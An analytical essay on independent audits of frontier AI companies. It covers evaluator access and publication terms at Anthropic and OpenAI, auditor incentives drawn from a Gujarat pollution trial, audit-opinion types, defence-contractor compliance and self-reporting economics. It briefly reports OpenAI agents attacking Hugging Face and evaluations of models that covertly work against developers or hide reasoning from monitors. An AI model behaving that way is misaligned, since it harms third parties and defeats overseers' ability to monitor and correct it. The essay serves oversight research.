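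- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also backchecked plants outside the scheme, without warning the plants' auditors. Only 55.7% of the backcheck readings were within the legal limit. The auditors' readings at the same plants were within the limit 28.8 percentage points more often. Since 44.3% of the backcheck readings broke the limit, the auditors had, on balance, reported about two thirds of the violations as passes.

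The pattern for dust and soot was especially suspicious. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of the plants, but only 19% of the backchecks fell in that range. An auditor making up a number would have reason to choose one there, because it passes without looking too good.

Under the new scheme, the excess of false passes fell from 28.8 points to 5.4, a drop of 81%. Some misreporting remained, as auditors' dust and soot readings still bunched below the limit more than the backcheck readings did. But some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the scheme than at plants that paid them directly.

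The plants in the scheme also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. They had the most to lose from accurate reports, since the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

### How much of this applies to AI

The trial introduced every part of the scheme at once, so it can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop a plant from adding a bribe, for example, and random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. An AI company that adopted only one part of the scheme couldn't count on the same result.

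Backchecks worked because pollution is easy to measure twice. Two competent teams who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar results on average. At an AI company, a second team could rerun a benchmark, but it couldn't measure whether "the risk is very low". Random assignment is also harder for AI companies, because it needs auditors who can replace each other. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. Frontier AI has a handful of evaluators, and a biology specialist like SecureBio can't easily stand in for METR.

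Gujarat's regulator could also cut off plants' utilities, and in the year before the trial it had done so at least once to about 10% of the plants. The White House accord in which AI companies promised independent assessments is voluntary, so more honest reports might change the companies' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

The result for firms that worked under both systems probably carries over best to AI audits. These firms had the same certification at every plant but reported differently depending on who chose and paid them. That is a reason not to rely too much on an evaluator's good reputation if the terms of its work are bad.

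### Four ways to tilt an honest audit

Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have invented readings. But a company can also get a flattering report from auditors who believe what they write, through its choice of auditor and its control over payment, access and publication.

Take the choice of auditor first. Suppose the evidence about a model's safeguards is ambiguous, and each of five competent evaluators has a 30% chance of honestly concluding that the safeguards are good enough. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is

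1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

A company that asks all five evaluators for their views before signing a contract can hire the most optimistic one. The public then reads one sincere, favourable report and never learns what the other four thought. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators.

The size of the fee can affect an audit, as in Gujarat, where a low fee led to fewer measurements. The hope of being hired again can also affect it. Many problems could fairly be called either "significant" or "minor", and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to prefer "minor".

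METR accepts no compensation for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens to run them with. Its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in other funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. Anthropic therefore can't put pressure on METR by withholding fees, but it can end METR's access to its models, and METR would then have much less to write about.

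Limits on access can mislead an evaluator even if the company answers every question truthfully. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. METR and Redwood Research originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they noticed gaps in the data, and the work took six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they could have written an honest report based on incomplete data.

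When the access begins also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

If a company must approve each report before publication, it can approve favorable ones quickly and delay critical ones. It can also redact the evidence behind a criticism but leave in the evidence behind praise, so that the criticism looks unsupported. Evaluators may soften a report themselves because they want to be invited back or want other companies to invite outside evaluators.

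METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had worried about deterring companies from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. That may well be right, but the changes in emphasis still matter because most people will know the report from a headline.

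### The talks over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, including control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it.

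Anthropic and OpenAI were apparently less generous in private talks. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, the companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. One of the people said the parties had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person.

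Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

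The sources are anonymous, but neither company's reply contradicts them much. Anthropic confirmed that it wants approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI's denial covers only the full text. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so a lot depends on what the company calls confidential.

The worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A detail of how a company trains its models can be both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging the risk. Restricting each evaluator to one company at a time would reduce leaks, but there are so few evaluators that some companies could be left without a good one.

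On 14 October METR proposed its own terms: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and about redactions. METR accepts that companies will redact some things, as long as readers are told.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

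This is the deepest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights but also have access close to an employee's.

METR's terms are much better than only being able to read a risk report and send questions. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has much weaker terms. It is in the first tier, so it needs permission to publish on perhaps the most frightening subject in the report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review.

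The ban on seeing the architecture could matter too. METR's earlier doubts about Claude were partly about reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and a design change might make such reasoning more common. METR could look for signs of this in the model's behaviour, but it might not know what had changed.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A more basic difference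 is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

Working inside a company may also make evaluators too friendly with its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, described auditors getting a badge and a desk and going to staff drinks on Fridays, until the people they have to criticise are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. It's hard to see how auditors could get that access without risking becoming too friendly, though regularly replacing some of them might help.

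Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong if the evaluator can say publicly that a redaction hides something important, though readers would still have to guess whether the company or the evaluator was right. A Financial Express columnist who invests in start-ups suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could cause harm. This would take the decision away from the company, which has the most to hide, and keep the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement on the record.

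### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the original Wall Street Journal report by Keach Hagey, Maxwell Zeff and Berber Jin, which said OpenAI had parted ways with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

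Balesni and Korbak had both helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In his post, which appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

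Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep its commitment to outside evaluators and to specify how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

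Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The company may have evidence of policy violations that it can't publish for legal reasons, or the violations may have been a pretext. Two of the researchers say OpenAI itself cited their contact with evaluators, so their claim rests on more than suspicion, but the remarks were spoken and only the people in the meetings can confirm them.

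The dismissals can damage audits even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know why a colleague was fired will be careful about what they tell METR. As METR's work at Anthropic showed, a false statement about how a company trained its models may come out only if someone inside the company reveals it. A company can therefore weaken its audits, possibly without meaning to, without changing the evaluators' contracts.

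### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give them narrower access, as the table shows. The table draws on the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on OpenAI's post as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

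| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI approves in advance which staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
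| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks on site; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

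A decent argument for the rule about conversations is that an engineer chatting over lunch may be wrong, while the company has to stand behind a formal statement. But auditors interview staff because they want a source other than the company, and under this rule the company has to vouch for that source unless Apollo finds other evidence.

The rule about which employees can talk to assessors worries critics more. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved employee who wants to report a problem to Apollo would therefore have to let OpenAI know first. This comes a few weeks after OpenAI fired two people who say it objected to their contacts with evaluators. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal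 Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can offer each of them different terms. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Because there are four separate deals, readers have to learn the limits of each before they can tell what a clean result means.

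Goodfire seems closer to a contractor than an auditor, since its work mainly helps OpenAI debug its models. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an auditor would normally have to disclose that sort of history.

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi notes. The agreements are still better than nothing, and METR's freedom to choose what to look for within the training run is valuable. But METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly stronger on access and publication.

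### Should governments license auditors?

These arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill, so some people want a formal market of licensed auditors. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes that the government set outcome-based safety standards and license "independent verification organisations" to check whether AI developers meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers certified by one of these organisations would get partial protection from lawsuits.

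Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that having licensed auditors uphold the government's standards would separate the technical facts from the political choices. Competition is supposed to make the auditors develop better ways of measuring safety, and any auditor that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. This account comes from *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* by Scholl, who finds the idea elegant but thinks it would fail.

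Scholl mainly compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate how safe the bundle was. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, but a strict agency would have lost business immediately. The penalties for lax ratings, by contrast, came years later and never threatened to put an agency out of business. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete the same way, by offering the least checking the government allows, quickly and cheaply.

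Scholl adds that customers might not correct this, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Unlike the buyer of a building, who doesn't want it to burn down, a business buying an AI service may see a light-touch auditor as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

The Gujarat trial supports Scholl on the central point. Those auditors also held certificates that the regulator could withdraw, yet they reported most violations as passes. A licence does little to keep audit reports accurate if the company can choose among the licence holders and nobody rechecks their work.

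Scholl argues, less convincingly, that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation in Fathom's plan. But in the second year in Gujarat, more accurate auditors earned more, which gave them a different reason to do well. An AI scheme could assign auditors at random and pay a bonus for findings that hold up when someone else repeats the test. Auditors would then compete on accuracy, at least for findings that can be checked this way.

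Desai, Schellman's chief executive, points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without saying who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, an evaluator could help design a company's controls and then assess them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, defined criteria and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial.

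Most of this is sensible. But Schellman sells accredited assurance services, so such rules would probably bring it business and might exclude small research groups that know more about AI. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything. Accreditation also wouldn't change who pays the auditor, an issue she mostly doesn't address.

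### Who checks the auditors?

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Evaluators can cite the standard when a company offers them only four days for an evaluation. But an evaluator who insists on it can lose the job to one who doesn't, unless companies or governments require it.

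Desai also calls for independent quality review, in which outsiders inspect an assessor's work. American accountants have had a strong version of this since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, when Congress created the PCAOB to decide who can audit listed companies, investigate auditors and fine them. But companies still paid their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported a rule that would have forced companies to change auditors regularly, but it didn't pass. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed what auditors gain or lose by telling the truth.

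A similar body for AI could go further and copy the backchecks. It could collect money from the companies, pay the evaluators, and repeat a random fifth of their tests without telling the evaluators which ones. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate audit at $1 million or more. If the repeats cost as much as the original tests, they would add at most about $200,000 to a $1 million audit, which isn't much for a frontier AI company. Getting its own access to the company's systems would be a bigger obstacle for the body.

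An outside reviewer could read the evaluator's contract, ask what the company refused to show, and compare the draft the company received with the published version. If a finding had changed from "significant" to "minor", the evaluator would have to explain what new evidence justified the change. The reviewer couldn't, however, reproduce a judgement that the overall risk is low.

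## How does an audit report record incomplete compliance?

An independent auditor with good access will nearly always find a requirement that the company doesn't meet. Accountants and certification bodies see this so often that they have standard ways to report it, and they treat "not yet met" as an ordinary finding. The finding is more serious if the company has said publicly that it already meets the requirement.

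### Four opinions

After examining a company's yearly accounts, an auditor gives one of four opinions. The most common is an unmodified or "clean" opinion (called "unqualified" for companies listed in the US), which means the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. An error is material if it could change a reasonable reader's decision.

The other three opinions are "modified". *Modified Audit Opinions* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, explains that the choice among them depends on whether the auditor found a misstatement or couldn't get enough evidence, and on whether the effects are limited or pervasive.

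| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified: fair "except for" the misstatement | Adverse: not fair |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified: fair "except for" the possible effects of what is missing | Disclaimer: no opinion |

IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* gives the international definition of "pervasive". An effect is pervasive if it reaches beyond particular items, or if those items make up a substantial proportion of the whole. A flaw in a disclosure is also pervasive if readers need that disclosure to understand the accounts. The auditor has to judge whether an effect is pervasive, since there is no fixed percentage.

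The same scheme applies to Acme's claim that it blocks and logs every flagged request. If the auditor can't test one of the 13 products, and that product carries a small share of the traffic, a qualified opinion would fit. If five of the products answered flagged requests, the opinion would be adverse. If Acme refused to hand over any logs, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

Readers can easily mistake a disclaimer for a neutral result. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, it states that the auditor "does not express an opinion", which sounds much milder than an adverse opinion, so a company with something to hide may prefer it. This is a good argument for drawing an adverse inference when a company refuses access, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

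### Exceptions and management's response

A Type 2 SOC 2 report gives more detail than an opinion on accounts because it includes the result for each control. An invented exception might read: "For 2 of 25 employees who left during the period, the company removed access to stored model files after 9 and 16 days instead of within one day."

The auditor then decides whether the company still met the criterion for controlling access. The auditor may decide that it did if the company collected both employees' laptops on their last day and nobody can reach the files without a company laptop. The report can then include both this exception and a clean opinion, so a customer who reads only the opinion will miss the exception.

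Management usually adds a response, such as "A fault in our personnel system delayed the notices. We fixed it on 12 May." This normally goes in a section that the auditor hasn't tested, and the auditor says so. The auditor has therefore verified the exception, but the repair is still only the company's claim, which the next report may confirm.

Whether a reader sees the exception depends on the report's dates. Suppose the fault lasted from January to 12 May. A Type 1 report dated 30 June could describe the controls on that day without mentioning the fault. A Type 2 report for January to June would list both late removals, even though the fault had been fixed by the end of that period. If the repair holds, the report for July to December will be clean, and a new customer who asks only for the latest report won't learn about the problem.

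A company that has just built a control can reasonably start with a Type 1 report, because the control has no track record to test. If a company goes back from Type 2 to Type 1 after a bad year, customers should ask why.

### Major and minor nonconformities

In certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor calls an unmet requirement a nonconformity and grades it as major or minor. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the company's management system works, for example because the company never carried out the risk assessments that the standard requires. A minor one is a lapse in a system that otherwise works, such as a missing approval on one of 15 risk assessments. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can together count as a major one.

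Certification bodies follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, when they respond to nonconformities. A company can't get its first certificate until the certification body has verified that every major nonconformity is fixed. If the body can't do this within six months of the main audit, it has to repeat that audit. For a minor nonconformity, the body only needs to accept the company's plan to fix it, and it checks the result at a later visit. Many certification bodies set shorter deadlines, often around 90 days for a major nonconformity.

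The company also has to deal with the cause. Adding the missing approval to the fifteenth assessment is only a "correction". To make another missing approval less likely, the company needs a "corrective action", such as changing the release software so that nobody can launch a model without an approval.

The certificate normally doesn't list minor nonconformities. A certified company may have several open ones, and a customer would have to ask for the audit report to find out.

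### Fourteen requirements out of twenty

A company's statement that its compliance is poor can get a clean opinion if the statement is accurate. According to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the US standard for this kind of work, an accountant can give an opinion either on whether the subject matter meets the criteria or on whether the company's assertion about it is fairly stated.

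Suppose an AI safety standard has 20 requirements, and on 30 September 2026 Acme meets 14 of them. It hasn't tested its filter under overload, has no procedure for employees to raise concerns, and fails four other requirements. Acme describes these same facts differently in each of the following versions.

Acme claims to meet all 20 requirements, but the auditor tests each one and finds six failures. Because six out of 20 is a substantial proportion, the auditor gives an adverse opinion: "In our opinion, because of the six failures described below, Acme's statement that it meets all 20 requirements is not fairly stated." If Acme had failed only one of the less important requirements, the auditor might have given a qualified opinion.

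Acme publishes a list that marks 14 of the standard's 20 requirements as met and six as unmet, with a date for finishing each of the six, the last on 31 March 2027. The auditor agrees with all 20 entries and gives a clean opinion, even though Acme fails the standard: "In our opinion, Acme's list fairly states, in all material respects, which of the 20 requirements Acme met on 30 September 2026."

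The auditor has to check each item on Acme's list as well as the total. If Acme had listed the overload test as done and a finished item as unmet, its count would still have been 14, but the list would have been wrong. The opinion doesn't cover whether Acme will finish by March. The auditor can check that the plan has a budget and staff, and that Acme has done the work due so far, but only a later audit can establish whether Acme kept to its dates.

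If Acme claims nothing, the auditor has no claim to give an opinion on. This differs from a disclaimer, which an auditor gives after taking on the work and failing to get enough evidence. A customer or regulator with the power to demand access could still have an auditor assess Acme directly against the standard. That auditor would report that Acme doesn't comply, even though Acme has made no false claim.

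The second version would let Acme mislead people by advertising "a clean audit opinion on our AI safety" and leaving out the number 14. The US rules limit this. If the engagement is about compliance itself and the auditor finds a material departure, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion directly on compliance, even if the company's own assertion admits the departure. The auditor can then give a clean opinion only if the engagement is about the accuracy of the list. Anyone who hears of a clean opinion therefore needs to know whether it covers compliance or only the list's accuracy.

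Investors in listed US companies already deal with a similar split. OpenExamPrep's *5.1 Audit Opinions and Modifications*, a study guide for accountants, notes that a company can get both an adverse opinion on its controls over financial reporting and a clean opinion on its accounts. This means the figures are right even though the company's own procedures couldn't be relied on to prevent errors.

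### Conditional status for defence contractors

The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has a formal status for companies that are nearly compliant. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Level 2 has 110 security requirements. According to Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy that sells help with CMMC, a company starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it fails, depending on how critical the requirement is.

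The rule lets a company hold a "conditional" Level 2 status with some requirements unmet, according to the unofficial copy in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*. The company must score at least 88 out of 110, or 80%. Each unmet requirement must be worth only one point, with an exception for companies that encrypt their data but use a product without the required federal validation. Six requirements must always be met, including having a written security plan and escorting visitors.

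Under these conditions, a company that fails 22 eligible one-point requirements can get conditional status with 88 points, while a company that fails only one five-point requirement can't, even though it has 105. This can look odd, but it makes sense if the five-point requirement is, for example, a second login step that would stop a thief with a stolen password. Readers learn little from a claim to meet "95% of requirements" unless they know what is in the other 5%.

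The company has to list its open requirements in a "plan of action and milestones", with tasks, resources and dates. It then has 180 days to meet them and pass a second assessment of those items, or its conditional status expires. It can win contracts in the meantime, as the Pentagon confirmed in a procurement rule in the Federal Register. *Subpart 204.75* of the defence procurement rules also requires the company to affirm its continuous compliance and to have had no change in compliance since it got the status.

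In practice, companies now often assess their own compliance. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the next phase of CMMC, which was due to begin in November. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens". A September memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The head of a five-person company told Congress that he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, make the necessary fixes and pay the assessor.

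Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. But the pause was still in force in mid-November. According to the department's *About CMMC* page, a company can still get conditional status after assessing itself. It has the same 180 days to close its open items, and it confirms the closure itself. The department says it will carry out some assessments of its own, so a company can't be sure its self-assessment will go unchecked.

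### A score of 104 that should have been −142

Defence contractors were already scoring their own cybersecurity before CMMC began. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 to the Defense Department, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

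These facts come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, and MORSECORP admitted them as part of the 2025 settlement. A score of 104 means a company has lost six points, and a score of −142 means it has lost 252 of a possible 313. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, MORSECORP must have failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements.

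The Justice Department doesn't explain how MORSECORP arrived at 104. The company may have misread the requirements or scored what it planned to do, so the score wasn't necessarily dishonest. Its failure to update the score for 11 months after the consultant's warning is harder to excuse. The False Claims Act prohibits false claims for government money. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first settlement under the Act based on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its score after a lower outside result.

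MORSECORP's poor security mattered too. Its contracts required it to implement all 110 controls, and it admitted that for about five years it hadn't done so. If it had accurately reported −142 straight away, it would still have been in breach of its contracts and far below the 88 points that CMMC later set for conditional status. But the army and air force would have known that their data was at risk and could have decided what to do about it.

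### What makes an admission useful

Suppose that nobody connected Acme's thirteenth product to the misuse filter when it opened. Acme could announce that it had "identified an opportunity to strengthen safeguards for a limited number of requests". Or it could write this:

> From 4 March to 9 July 2026, a product we run for one large customer sent requests to our model without passing them through the misuse filter. The team had copied the product's settings from a test system in which the filter is off. The product handled about 40,000 requests. We had already deleted 9,000 of them and can't check those. We have now run the other 31,000 through the filter. It flagged 12, and the model had answered nine of those. By 30 September our head of infrastructure will change our launch software so that no product can launch without the filter. In October our auditor will send test requests to every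 product in our billing records.

Acme's original claim about flagged requests remains technically true, because a missing filter can't flag requests. The admission is still worth making, since customers would have assumed the filter was there.

The cause may be the most useful part, because the auditor can check the other 12 products for copied settings. Other customers would have learned nothing from "human error." The dates show that the problem lasted four months, which Acme could have obscured by giving only the day it found out. Readers can use the figures to estimate what is missing. If the deleted requests were like the others, the filter would have flagged three or four of them. This estimate is rough, because the deleted requests may all come from the first weeks, when people were trying things out.

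Naming the person responsible and giving a deadline make it possible to notice if nothing happens. The October test matters because the auditor will use the billing records rather than Acme's own list of products, which has already been wrong.

The standard plans for defence contractors cover only part of this. According to Exostar, which sells compliance software, each entry needs the control, the responsible party, the planned actions, start and completion dates, milestones, the actions the company took, and the status. These fields are enough to track a repair, but they don't record the cause or what happened while the control was missing.

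Even a plan with every field filled in can be useless. Ancitus' *Plan of Action & Milestones*, a guide for CMMC applicants, warns about target dates that passed months ago without an update and vague steps such as "Fix the problem". Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) notes that contractors can also keep an "operational plan of action", which has no timeline for repairs and is different from the plan with the 180-day limit. Both plans have "plan of action" in their names, so a customer who hears that a gap is "in the plan of action" should ask which one.

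Accurate statements can hide inaction for years. Acme could publish the same list in 2026, 2027 and 2028, with 14 requirements met and six "in progress", and get a clean opinion on it each time. To prevent this, the auditor could require the list to show when each item first appeared, its original deadline and how often Acme has moved that deadline. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, call for auditors to trace earlier findings and check whether independent auditors verified the repairs. They also call for companies to retest repaired models, where appropriate under deliberate attack. A model retrained to refuse one harmful request may still answer a reworded one.

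A company may still be working on a problem after a long delay. Protecting model files against a foreign intelligence service could take years, and a strict 180-day limit might tempt a company to declare the work finished before it is. For slow repairs like this, the auditor can look at what the company has spent, which intermediate steps it has finished, and how it limits the danger in the meantime. If the company has moved the deadline three times and can't show any of these, "in progress" is probably no longer accurate.

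Humble language can't replace these details, because an auditor can't test a statement like "We don't always get it right, and we have a lot to learn," even though it sounds candid.

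## Does the law treat a company better for reporting its own shortfalls?

Acme's detailed admission about its thirteenth product would help its customers, but it would also give a regulator most of what it needs to bring a case against Acme. A company in that position will compare what it would lose by confessing with what it would lose by keeping quiet. Economists have a simple model of this choice, which shows how much a law has to offer before a company loses less by confessing.

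### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start from the fact that authorities catch only some violations. Suppose a company has broken a rule, the fine is $10 million, and the authorities have a 20% chance of finding out. If the company stays silent, its expected fine is

0.2 × $10 million = $2 million

If the regulator charges slightly less than $2 million to companies that come forward, a company that only wants to minimise its expected costs will confess. This hardly makes breaking the rule more attractive, because the company already expected to pay about $2 million. The regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and a company that dislikes risk can replace an uncertain penalty with a fixed charge.

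This calculation leaves out publicity. Suppose the company also loses $3 million in business whenever the violation becomes public, however that happens. The expected costs are now:

Reporting: $2 million + $3 million = $5 million

Silence: 0.2 × ($10 million + $3 million) = $2.6 million

Even waiving the fine wouldn't be enough, since reporting would still cost $3 million. The regulator would have to pay the company more than $400,000 to confess. In general, let p be the chance of detection, F the full fine, c the cost of publicity and r the reduced charge for confessing. The company reports if r + c is less than p(F + c), or equivalently if

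r < pF − (1 − p)c

If the regulator keeps the report confidential, the company avoids the cost of publicity and prefers paying $2 million to an expected loss of $2.6 million from staying silent. If the regulator waives the fine instead, the company will confess once the chance of detection exceeds about 23%. Waiving the fine would also be enough if customers punished concealment more than the violation itself, so that exposure by somebody else cost the company more than $5 million in business, compared with the $3 million it loses by confessing.

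### What the AI laws require

The table compares the main AI laws on these points. "Framework" is short for safety framework.

| Law | What companies must audit or disclose | False statements | What an admission earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, and a yearly independent audit from 2028; serious incidents within 72 hours | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No set discount or time to fix the problem |
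| California SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments; serious incidents within 15 days; no audit | The same ban; up to $1 million | No set discount or time to fix the problem |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California, but incidents within 72 hours | Banned; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No set discount or time to fix the problem |
| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory; the state will designate qualified auditors | An auditor can lose its designation | A court may consider the fact that an audit took place |
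| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | The state can strike off an auditor that breaks the rules | Nothing for the audited company |
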